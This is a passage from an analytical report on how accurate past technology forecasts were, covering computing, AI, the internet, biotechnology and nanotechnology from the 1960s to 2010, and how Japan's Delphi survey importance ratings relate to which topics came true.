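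Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks this is a separate question from whether their forecasts were useful. On this view, someone who is right about 40 to 50% of interesting, non-obvious predictions decades ahead has done reasonably well. That seems fair for a reader who wants ideas about what might happen. It is less reassuring for a ministry that has to divide a budget, because it could not tell from the list which predictions would turn out to be right.

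### Larger collections

The Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Department of Defense, built a much larger set of forecasts. Its analysts drew them from academic, industrial and government documents, kept those specific enough to check, and looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event had happened. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first round verified 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension brought the total to 1,055.

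The analysts called a forecast successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this test, but only 14% of longer ones did.

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they couldn't explain the difference from their data. They tested nine characteristics of each forecast, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. The type of technology did not, so the finding is weaker evidence of a computing advantage than it first appears. They also found that experts were best at predicting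 whether an event would happen, while forecasts based on numerical data were best at predicting when. Ranking technologies by their impact over a fixed period requires both, because a technology that arrives late has less time to have an effect.

Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and verified 435 of them. About 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded, close to the 41% for population and other demographic subjects. Economic forecasts did significantly worse than any other kind, at 18 or 19%. Probably few of them predicted the effects of a single technology, but ranking technologies by economic impact also requires economic forecasts. The subject may not be the only reason for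 the low success rate, since over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which also had a fairly low success rate overall.

Expert opinion did badly too, with 10 successes in 61 predictions. All but one of the 61 came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. Some of the RAND predictions were also very hard to interpret. One was that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon, which sounds like the bazooka, introduced in 1942.

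Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but the results don't show this. With a few outliers removed, the expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, and the statistical test showed only that this wasn't significantly worse than guessing. The benchmark is also doubtful. It assumes that every event will occur within a 59-year window, with each year equally likely, which sets the chance far too high for human hibernation and too low for continued population growth. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, calls such benchmarks unconvincing, including the one in the study Muehlhauser had commissioned.

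Military forecasts provide the clearest evidence since Albright's that accuracy differs between fields. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in the areas they knew, giving partial credit at their discretion. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

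That last figure is partly an artefact of contradictory forecasts. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while others predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. The sources disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so at least two of the category's nine forecasts were certain to fail. Even if all four had scored zero, leaving them out would raise the average for physical technologies only to about 0.72, still well below 0.87. The overall gap is also statistically significant whether or not half-correct forecasts count as successes.

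### Why did computing do better?

By 1967 the parts used in computers and communications had been getting better and cheaper for years, and Albright thinks this made accurate long-term forecasts possible. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. Mullins's results fit this explanation, since forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, more often than forecasts from any other method with a reasonable sample.

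But Kahn and Wiener may not have been following the cost trend, since they missed the personal computer. Extending the trend far enough would have shown that individuals could one day afford their own computers. The trend may still have helped their forecasts, because almost any proposed use of computing becomes affordable when computing gets thousands of times cheaper, whether or not the forecaster expected the price to fall.

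Much of the computing advantage could come from ordinary optimism that happened to pay off in one field. The early history of computer forecasts suggests this. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises research by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho on what people expected of computers up to 1964. Experts expected too little in the 1940s. In the 1950s their forecasts became wildly optimistic, and proved right only because sales soared too. AT&T was just as optimistic about its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, but customers didn't want it. Kay makes a similar point about the 1967 list. Someone who projected past progress forward would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport, medicine and lifestyle, and too little only in electronics.

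Easier questions might also account for some of the gap. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so their spread was much easier to predict than hibernation. Arb tried to allow for difficulty by rating how far each prediction departed from what people thought at the time. Clarke did better on his difficult predictions than on all his predictions (58% against 47%), and Asimov did slightly better, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right. This comparison doesn't help much, because the scorers rated difficulty decades later, when they could easily know which predictions had come true. It is hard to call a failed prediction "prescient", the label for the top of their scale. A poll taken when the forecasts were made would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have taken one.

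Kott and Perconti's test may also have favoured information technology. They counted a technology as available if anyone in a developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Meeting that standard usually costs less for a sensor or software than for a new kind of tank.

A score can depend heavily on how lenient the judge is. Hines reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. Karnofsky recounts that outside assessors found about as many true as false among Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, and judged 52% of those for 2019 flatly false. The programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. These graders didn't all mark the same predictions, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range. However, leniency is a poor explanation for the gap between fields. Albright used one panel for the whole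 list, so its members would have had to be lenient about computers and harsh about everything else. That is possible, since people who use computers every day may readily agree that a vague prediction about computers came true, but there is no direct evidence of it.

Selection affects the overall scores more than it affects the differences between fields. People remember forecasts that proved right or attracted attention, and evaluators then drop the ones they can't check. Mullins's study left out over 40% of the usable forecasts for this reason. Karnofsky tried to avoid picking people for their successes by choosing three novelists, and the novelists' scores of 32 to 47% are in the same range as Kahn and Wiener's.

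A more serious problem is that every comparison showing an advantage for computing covers much the same period. Albright's forecasts ran to 2000 and Kott and Perconti's to 2020, and computing boomed throughout. The two studies used different forecasters and judges, but both covered the same boom. Wise's predictions predate the electronic computer. There is good evidence that forecasts about computing came true unusually often in the late twentieth century. It is much less clear whether information technology is always easier to forecast, or whether optimists about any field do well while it is booming.

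### From accuracy to rank

Albright's 80% hit rate shows that people in 1967 knew computers would spread, but not that they thought computers would matter more than nuclear power or medicine. A hit rate gives every forecast the same weight. Business computing and satellite television were both among the four best-rated items on the list, and each counts as one success, although few people would say they changed society equally.

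The gap between fields could count against Kahn and Wiener as judges of rival technologies, because nothing in their stated confidence suggests they foresaw it. They put all nine fields on one list of "very likely" innovations and endorsed 90 to 95% of the estimates. If they had known how much more often computing forecasts would come true than those for transport or energy, they would have been less sure about flying platforms than about business computers. The few items they doubted may all have been outside computing, but 5 or 10 doubts among 100 can't account for a difference between 80% and less than 50%.

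That kind of error would damage a ranking. Suppose a panel thinks that two technologies would matter equally if they arrived by 2000, and is 90% sure of each. It will rank them equally. If the true chances are 80% and 45%, the first has almost twice the expected impact and should rank clearly higher. Overestimating both chances by the same proportion wouldn't have changed the order, but being equally confident in fields with different chances of success ranks the disappointing ones too high.

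Experts can also be right about a field but miss what is most important in it. The National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992), a study for the US Army, forecast what technology would be available in 10 to 15 years. It covered eight groups of technologies, with computing, AI and robotics in one and biotechnology in another. In *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (2009), Lyons, Chait and Valdes found that about a quarter of *STAR 21*'s predictions were right on target after 15 years. The experts foresaw faster computers and an explosion of information, but not the impact of the internet and the web or the spread of wireless technology and personal devices.

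## How did experts compare computing, networks, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI between 1970 and 2010?

Most experts of the period compared technologies only within their own field. AI researchers compared AI products with one another, and software executives compared developments in computing. *STAR 21*, a study by the Army's advisers, covered both computing and biotechnology. Experts who compared different fields usually wrote only a sentence or two and gave no time horizon. Enough of these comparisons survive to trace how opinion changed from decade to decade.

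### AI products for the 1980s

Governments were losing confidence in AI in the early 1970s. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and the US defence research agency cut its funding at about the same time. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of old AI forecasts, found that few experts after about 1973 seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Experts already disagreed in 1972, when a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

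In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) listed products that AI might make possible and ran a Delphi survey asking when each would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale. They also asked whether each product's uses and social effects were likely and desirable. Their article in IEEE Spectrum (1974) describes a list of 21 products and a panel of 41 AI experts. In a parallel workshop, engineers acted as consultants to an imaginary company choosing its first product line. They agreed that more than half of the products were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years.

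The Delphi panel expected prototypes of a machine that could learn any new game by 1980, a tutor almost as good as a human teacher by the early 1980s, and a typewriter that took dictation at normal speed by the mid-1980s. Software for dictating at normal speed went on sale in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi from their rules in 2017, and people began using chatbots as tutors on a large scale only in the 2020s. The panel's dates were too early, in some cases by about 40 years, but the list was a good guide to what people would eventually want from AI. Firschein and colleagues had warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later.

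They also found that the panellists' ratings of their own expertise were a poor way to weight their answers. The ratings were meant to give more weight to those who knew most, but true experts underrated themselves and novices overrated themselves, so nearly everyone came out as "moderately expert". Some panellists also disliked the whole approach and answered half-heartedly.

The survey covered only AI products, so it doesn't show how AI researchers ranked AI against its rivals. Biologists first moved genes from one species into another that same year, and the first microprocessor had gone on sale two years earlier. A government official could have used the survey to judge whether to expect robot tutors before artificial organs, but not whether to fund either of them ahead of computer networks.

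### Home terminals and home computers

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, reported to the US National Science Foundation on *videotex*, which let people at home call up pages of text from a central computer. According to The New York Times that June, the group expected such services to change society as profoundly as the car and commercial television had. It also expected 40% of American households to have a two-way service by the end of the century.

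Videotex failed in the United States. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed its service, Viewtron, in 1986, less than three years after launching it. But a government survey in August 2000 found that 41.5% of American households had internet access. The forecast was therefore completely wrong if it was about videotex but almost exactly right if it was about two-way information services. Japan's forecast about ISDN poses the same problem, but the forecasters also compared ISDN's impact with that of two other technologies. A judge who reads that forecast broadly can reasonably call the comparison with television a success too.

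Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, also compared home terminals with television. Writing in 1983 for a meeting on the future of AI, she warned that terminals might isolate people even more than television did, because people would work and shop from their sitting rooms. Both forecasts ranked networks highly, and both imagined households using terminals, although most later had personal computers instead.

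The most famous dismissal of the home computer is weaker evidence of expert misjudgment than it looks. In 1977 Ken Olsen, the president of the computer maker Digital Equipment, said that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. Olsen later said he meant a central computer that would run the household, controlling the lights and doors. On that reading, his remark was a fairly accurate forecast for the next thirty years.

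### The bets on AI

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The machines were meant to reason logically from large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut. Companies were also buying *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One helped Digital Equipment configure customers' orders and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

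The Fifth Generation is better evidence of how Japan's industry ministry ranked approaches within computing than of how it ranked AI against other technologies. In the same year, the ministry began another long programme, covering biotechnology, new materials and new electronic devices. With the Fifth Generation, it was betting that machines built for reasoning would overtake ordinary ones, but they did not. When the project ended in 1992, its researchers had working parallel machines but few customers, because cheap general-purpose processors had improved so quickly. AI later came to depend on highly parallel hardware, but for training neural networks, which the project had not set out to do.

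Boden did better on this point, arguing in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, eds., 1983) that progress in AI did not depend on the Fifth Generation. Boden called the properties of large parallel systems an extremely important area of research and pointed to "connectionist" work, the forerunner of today's neural networks. Boden also expected expert systems to multiply enormously within ten years, but thought machine learning would remain hard for much longer.

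Other observers were unsure how to judge the boom. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which advised British companies on computing, told its members that no topic in computing confused managers more, perhaps because the press covered it so heavily. In 1984 Fortune magazine called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. It was comparing the excitement about the two technologies, and the same article predicted that expert systems would improve on human experts in very few applications. At a panel that year, senior AI researchers also warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", a term they coined for a collapse in support.

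Governments thus rated AI low in 1973 and high in 1982, and had lost interest again by the early 1990s. AI's long-run importance cannot have changed each time their views did. They seem to have been reacting to recent demonstrations and disappointments, which can help predict the next five years but are little help in predicting the next fifty.

In their preface, Trappl and Vasko mention a recent survey that seems to provide the ranking missing elsewhere. They say Nobel laureates predicted that computers, AI and robotics would have the most influence in the next century. If that is what the laureates said, eminent scientists from different fields ranked computing above biotechnology and energy in 1983, and they deserve a lot of credit.

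*Nobel Prize winners differ on most important breakthroughs* (1983), published in The Christian Science Monitor four months earlier, probably describes the same survey. It reports that a Chicago museum informally questioned 24 American laureates, most of whom expected computers and robots to influence society even more than they already had. This compares computing's future with its own past, so a laureate could agree and still expect biotechnology to matter more. When asked which field would produce the greatest scientific discovery of the next 50 years, almost half the laureates chose the brain and two chose energy. The museum may also have asked for a ranking that the newspaper left out. But if the newspaper's account is complete, somebody turned a statement about computers' growing influence into a ranking when retelling it.

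### The internet, from 1993 to 1995

In 1993 a writer in Wired guessed that future generations would remember the era more for gene mapping and the internet than for the Sears Tower. It was a good guess, but the writer didn't say whether gene mapping or the internet would matter more. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions about the internet made between 1993 and 1995, drawing on Wired, The New York Times, other newspapers and magazines, and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*.

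Book and Frontani modelled their study of internet predictions on an earlier study of telephone predictions. Most of the telephone predictions were about how widely available the telephone would be, how people would use it and what side effects would follow. Internet forecasters talked more about what would happen when so much information became public, including effects on democracy, business and relations between countries. Many expected the internet to transform society, the economy and schools, but Book and Frontani also found enough doubters to give them their own categories.

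This shows that anyone ranking technologies in 1995 could easily have found experts who expected great things of networks, but not that those experts could tell which technologies would succeed. Wired often hired enthusiasts to write about one another, and sometimes about themselves. Nobody has collected predictions about gene therapy or nanotechnology from the same years in the same way. If experts were promising that those would transform society too, the internet predictions would have succeeded more because of their subject than because of the experts' judgment.

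Experts had largely stopped including AI in such comparisons. Muehlhauser traces many of the published forecasts of human-level AI to a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s.

### What the Microsoft memos ranked

Bill Gates came closer to writing down a ranking. In a May 1995 memo to Microsoft's executives, reproduced in Petri's *20 Years Later*, he called the internet "the most important single development" since the IBM PC of 1981. He put it above even the graphical user interface, the windows and icons on which Microsoft had built much of its business. He also predicted that cheap communication would reach most homes and businesses within a decade, which was about right for the United States.

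In a newspaper column from the same year, which Elon University keeps in its database of early predictions, Gates made almost the same claim but limited it to the computer industry. His ranking therefore puts networks above other developments in computing but doesn't compare them with biotechnology.

Gates's memo also came late. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 26th* presents it as a response to the discovery that Microsoft had fallen behind on the internet. Jon Mittelhauser, who helped start the browser company Netscape, recalls in The 1995 Blog's *25 years on* (2020) that in 1994 Microsoft hardly knew what a web browser was. Gates admitted in the memo that he had raised his estimate of the internet's importance in several stages. By then there was plenty of evidence of its growth, since the number of servers in the United States had risen from 130 to 100,000 in two years,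 according to Book and Frontani. If Gates had written a ranking in 1990, he might have left the internet out.

Luu still regards this memo, and others from Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, as some of the best technology forecasting on record. Luu graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that none of those with enough clear predictions to score got more than 10% right. For contrast, Luu then looked at people with a better record, including Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's head of research, who wrote the memo "Road Kill on the Information Highway" in 1993. Luu credits them with "uncanny accuracy" about the future and the relative importance of different technologies. For example, they saw that the browser could become a platform for other software and matter more than any operating system, including Microsoft's.

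Luu could not give the memos a percentage score because they contain few dates, but judged their overall vision to be about as good as that of Steve Yegge, a programmer who made nine predictions in 2004. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 when Luu took the predictions literally, and 7 or 8 when Luu gave credit for getting the direction right. Luu scored the futurists literally, so part of the gap between them and Microsoft comes from the scoring method. The futurist Patrick Dixon scored 10%, but Luu thought Dixon was much better on the big picture than that score suggests.

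Selection is a bigger problem. Luu chose the good forecasters from memory and acknowledges that this could introduce several biases. If a hundred executives each ranked five technologies at random, about four would score 0.9 or better on rank correlation with the actual outcome, and those are the executives whose memos people would remember. The problem is worse because the memos became public through the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, which centred on web browsers. Lawyers looking for evidence about browsers would naturally find memos by people who took the internet seriously, and would have no reason to publish one by someone who bet on something else.

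Luu partly answers this by noting that the memos give detailed reasons, and reasons that hold up are stronger evidence of skill than a correct guess. After joining Google in 2013, Luu also found that trends that had looked mysterious from outside, such as the importance of mobile phones and deep learning, were fairly obvious to people with the company's data. But Luu points out that good information is not enough, since Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor as chief executive, had equally good information when he predicted that the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

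The memos are reasonable evidence that well-informed insiders can sometimes rank technologies within their own field, but they don't show whether the same people could compare computing with medicine. The physicist Michio Kaku attempted something closer to that kind of comparison in *Visions* (1997), which covered quantum physics, computing and biotechnology and drew on interviews with more than 150 scientists. Luu graded the predictions in roughly the first half of the book and found 3% correct. Kaku had expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020, partly because it did not rely on quantum effects as optical fibre did. Luu was the only grader and is harsher than most, but there is no sign that consulting scientists from many fields helped Kaku.

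### A revolution in medicine?

Around 2000, biotechnology probably attracted the highest expectations of the five technologies. The geneticists Craig Venter and Daniel Cohen had written that the twenty-first century would belong to biology as the twentieth had belonged to physics. When President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. In 2001, NDRI, a defence research institute at RAND, wrote a report for US intelligence officials on technology trends to 2015. Its chapter on trends opens with genomics, cloning and new drugs, which gives some idea of what seemed most urgent, though the order of topics isn't a ranking.

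In *What Is the Most Important Invention in the Past Two Thousand Years?* (1999), a survey by the website Edge, one physicist chose the programmable computer and predicted that the development of AI would be profound. The physicist judged inventions by their effect on the next 2,000 years, so it is too early to assess the answer.

Rapid improvement in DNA sequencing supported the optimists about biotechnology. The National Academies noted in the early 2000s that sequencing speed had doubled every 29 months in the mid-1980s and was doubling every 13 months by 2000, a rate that would increase it about 600-fold in a decade.

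Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin challenged these expectations in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004). They compared spending on medical research with outputs such as patents and new drugs, and found that output had not kept up. They argued that biotechnology was spreading slowly and step by step, as most major technologies have, and that policymakers had greatly overestimated the speed and extent of its effects. Michael Hopkins, Martin, Nightingale and two colleagues made the same case at greater length in 2007. They looked at the techniques companies used to find drugs, the products that reached patients and the way the industry was organised, and again found gradual change rather than the revolution others had claimed.

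Later evidence has mostly supported them on speed. Scientists published a method for making identical antibodies in 1975, and the antibody drug Humira first became the world's best-selling medicine in 2012. In 1990 researchers showed that injected mRNA could work in mice, thirty years before the first mRNA vaccines. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

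The evidence on the extent of biotechnology's impact supports the sceptics less. Antibodies have become standard treatments for several cancers and for arthritis, and American regulators now approve about twice as many new drugs a year as they did in the 2000s. Nightingale and Martin had not denied that biotechnology would matter. Someone who read them in 2004 and ranked its impact low would have been fairly accurate about the next ten years, but could turn out to be wrong about the next fifty.

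Biotechnology also complicates Albright's view that steady improvement made computing easier to forecast, because sequencing improved faster than computing. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 in 2015. But a falling cost helps forecasters only if cost was what held the technology back. Cheaper chips make computers cheaper almost at once, but cheaper sequencing does not shorten clinical trials or reveal how a disease works.

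### Two kinds of nanotechnology

The largest claims of the period were about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", the machines that molecular nanotechnology would need. He argued that they could make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves, and that related machines could repair the body's cells. Anyone who accepted these claims would have to rank nanotechnology above manufacturing, medicine and computing, because it would transform all three.

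A claim this large can distort a ranking even if few people believe it. Suppose a panel gives assemblers a 5% chance of arriving by 2015 and thinks they would matter a hundred times as much as personal computers. Their expected impact is then five times that of personal computers. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, assemblers belong at the bottom of the ranking. Few experts can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and they disagreed completely about assemblers. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible.

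Drexler also expected AI to play an important part, because people would need automated systems to design such complicated machines. About twenty years after the first conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the institute's *Nanotech and AI* judged that this prediction had come true so quickly that people took it for granted, since nobody could design a modern chip by hand. It then guessed that "real AI" was about a decade away and "real nanotech" a decade behind it. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two technologies. It was about which would arrive first, and so far the order looks right, although a decade was too short for AI. The guess appeared on the website of an institute devoted to nanotechnology, so the writer had no obvious motive for favouring AI.

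Officials had in mind a kind of nanotechnology that did not require assemblers. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in 2001 the National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would account for $1 trillion a year in products and services by about 2015, including roughly $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for electronics and $180 billion for drugs.

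Whether the forecast came true depends almost entirely on which sales are counted. Lux Research, a consultancy, estimated that sales of "nano-enabled" products passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years early. BCC Research, a market research firm, put the nanotechnology market at about $26 billion in 2014, roughly a fortieth of that. Lux counted the full price of finished products containing nanotechnology, while BCC counted much more narrowly. For a $30,000 car with a $30 nanotechnology coating, Lux's approach can add a thousand times as much to the total as BCC's.

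The broad definition dates from the original forecast, which included all drugs that would depend on nanotechnology, whatever else went into them. But such a total is useless for comparing technologies. A car counted in the total also contains software, plastics and steel, and if each were credited with the full price, their combined value would be several times the car's price.

Electronics easily met the broad definition of nanotechnology. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades, and soon after the forecast the smallest parts of a chip fell below 100 nanometres, the usual threshold for nanotechnology. By 2015 nearly the whole semiconductor industry qualified, with sales of about $335 billion. The forecast for electronics was therefore roughly right, but chipmakers would have made those transistors smaller without a nanotechnology programme. Crediting the sales to nanotechnology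 means either subtracting them from computing or counting them twice.

### AI's place in the converging technologies report

In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report based on a workshop of scientists and officials. They expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to merge over the next two decades. Neither robotics nor AI was among the four, although Bill Joy had warned two years earlier that robotics was one of three technologies to fear.

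AI appears in the report mainly as robots and software agents that would be much more useful to people than existing ones. This is one of about twenty hoped-for developments, along with wearable sensors and fast connections between brains and machines. The editors did not rank these developments, but they thought all of them had a common basis because all matter is built up from the nanoscale. In effect, they treated nanotechnology as the foundation and AI as one of many uses.

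The two decades ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The editors had not seen AI as a leading technology in its own right. They could generously be credited with naming the right field, since AI can be counted as information technology, but their four headings cover so much of modern science that almost any important invention would have fallen under one of them.

### Promises and money

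Roco had also been one of the chief planners of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and he co-edited the report that contained the trillion-dollar forecast. This was not improper, since the person running a programme often knows the field best, but someone asking Congress for money has a reason to choose the largest number they can defend.

Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist, argued in *Promising Technology* (1993) that scientists make promises to attract support, and that once a funder accepts a promise, the scientists have to pursue it as a target. Rivals, he argued, then make their own promises to avoid losing out. In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Frank Geels and Wim Smit examined failed predictions about transport and communications and concluded that early promises tend to be too high partly because the people making them need attention and money.

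People in these fields have blamed the pursuit of money for both exaggerated forecasts and disappointing results. In 1982 the AI researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, AI researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A Foresight Institute writer thought that AI and nanotechnology had each begun with an ambitious vision, but that funding then attracted people who were more interested in the money, so most research went into short-term applications.

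Exaggeration, like other errors, changes a ranking only when it is greater in some fields than in others. People are likely to exaggerate a field's prospects most when the field is new, has few products and depends on a handful of funders. By 1995 the internet no longer fitted that description, and the US government stopped funding it because private investment could sustain it. Internet companies then made extravagant promises to investors, so forecasts were still exaggerated after public funding ended.

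The evidence for this bias is suggestive but incomplete. Most of it comes from histories of particular fields, often chosen because they had disappointed people. Nobody seems to have compared forecasts by scientists seeking money with forecasts by equally knowledgeable people with nothing to gain. Computer scientists needed grants too, and many of their forecasts came true. A promise can also help make itself come true by attracting money for research. An official comparing five proposals would have good reason to mark down the figures from the field that most needed money, but would have little idea how much to mark them down.

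### The record by decade

None of these experts ranked all five technologies, so the table combines statements about different sets of technologies and time horizons. The outcomes cover roughly the next twenty years.

| Decade | What leading sources put first | What they put low or left out | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970s | Firschein and colleagues' panel expected AI tutors and dictation machines by the mid-1980s | The panel did not consider AI's rivals; the British and US governments cut AI funding | Personal computers spread first, and the AI products came much later |
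| 1980s | Japan, the United States and Britain backed AI; Nobel laureates expected more from computers and robots | Networks appeared mainly as videotex and home terminals | Personal computers and then the internet spread widely, while expert systems faded |
| 1990s | Gates put the internet above everything in computing since 1981; Venter and Cohen expected a century of biology | Human-level AI, which interested few people outside a small group of futurists | The internet changed daily life within ten years, and biotechnology changed medicine slowly |
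| 2000s | The National Science Foundation forecast a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market; NDRI's chapter on trends opened with genomics | AI, which Roco and Bainbridge included only under broader headings | Smartphones and then AI spread fastest, nanoscale materials went into other products, and assemblers did not arrive |

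## What do large expert surveys show about importance ratings and their biases?

In each of Japan's national Delphi surveys, experts from every branch of science and engineering scored hundreds of possible technologies on one scale of importance. Germany adapted the method for a survey published in 1993, and Austria ran its own version from 1996 to 1998. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives weaker evidence than an actual ranking of rival technologies by expected impact would, mainly because of how the organisers collected the scores.

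### How a topic gets its score

*The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), describes the procedure used in 1996. NISTEP has run the surveys since the fifth. Committees in 14 fields wrote 1,072 topics, each describing a development in one sentence, and about 3,600 experts completed both rounds. They rated each topic as extremely important to Japan, important, somewhat important or not important. These ratings are scored 100, 50, 25 and 0, and their average is the topic's importance index.

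One topic was a technology for manipulating single atoms and molecules. Of those who rated it, 46% called it extremely important, 46% important and 7% somewhat important, so its index was 46 + 23 + 1.75, or about 71. The average index for all topics was 62.

The index doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A topic scores 50 if everyone rates it important, or if half the panel rates it extremely important and the other half rates it not important at all.

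A bigger problem is that nobody compared the fields. Each panel rated only topics in its own field, with 132 people rating health and 242 rating communication, and NISTEP then merged the scores into a single top 100. A field could therefore rank high because its technologies matter more or because its panel rated more generously.

NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), an overview of the twelfth survey, defines importance as a topic's present importance to Japan, whether for people's wellbeing, global problems or knowledge, so the ratings also don't quite measure future impact. An expert can call earthquake prediction extremely important because Japan badly needs it, without expecting anyone to achieve it.

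### How many topics came true

Assessors sort old topics into realised, partly realised and unrealised. In 1996 they called a topic partly realised if only some of the developments it named had happened, its wording was open to interpretation, or part of its requirement had been met. The table shows the results for each of the first five surveys about twenty years later. Most of the figures come from the *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. For the second survey, the study's chart appears to show 63% of topics as partly realised, but NISTEP's own count gives 63% for full and partial realisation together, so the table uses NISTEP's count.

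| Survey published | Assessed | Fully realised | Fully or partly realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 64% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 71% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 71% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 68% |

The share of topics that came at least partly true barely changed, but the share that came fully true fell by almost two-thirds. The topics changed between surveys, so this doesn't show that Japan's experts got worse. Short-range forecasts made up 24% of the topics in the first survey and 32% in the second, but less than 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about whether a technology would be in widespread use, which is hard to judge and tends to be rated "partly" true.

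Partial credit can also change which field looks most predictable. When NISTEP's assessors reviewed the second survey in 1996, they found that 42% of information topics had fully come true, compared with 17% of health topics. Including topics that had partly come true raised the figures to 64% for information and 83% for health. Energy scored low on both measures, at 14% and 24%, while environment rose from 6% to 55%.

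Full successes are probably the better guide, since the assessors could be so generous with partial ones that almost any field with active research could qualify. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that the assessors judged to have arrived more than five years early. Nine were in life science or health, and all thirteen were only partly realised. One was artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, which experts had expected in 2017 and assessors marked as partly realised by the end of 2009. Another was explaining how individuals age and using the knowledge in therapy.

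### Were important topics more likely to come true?

NISTEP compared importance with realisation for all 1,300 topics in the first two surveys, including some that were not due until after the assessment in 1996. Combining its figures for the two surveys gives these results:

| Importance index | Topics | Fully realised | Fully or partly realised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 165 | 22% | 72% |
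| 50 to 90 | 886 | 22% | 57% |
| 40 to 50 | 133 | 16% | 43% |
| Below 40 | 116 | 15% | 33% |

These figures fit Yokoo's finding that topics with low ratings came true less often. But topics in the highest group were no more likely to come fully true than those in the broad middle. They were more likely to come partly true, although this may be because assessors gave partial credit freely in fields such as health, where people tend to rate topics highly.

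Results for all five surveys are similar. On average, topics that fully came true had scored 65.5 out of 100, those that partly came true 67.2, and those that failed 61.6. A difference of four to six points is too small to help anyone choose between two well-regarded technologies.

Even this modest relationship might not reflect foresight. Governments and companies put more money and effort into technologies they consider important, and the Japanese surveys exist partly to inform those decisions. A topic with a low score may also have failed because nobody needed it, in which case the score predicted the failure because the experts had judged the topic's importance correctly. Yokoo notes that topics abandoned for lack of demand had tended to get lower ratings.

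### Did the top-rated topics prove important?

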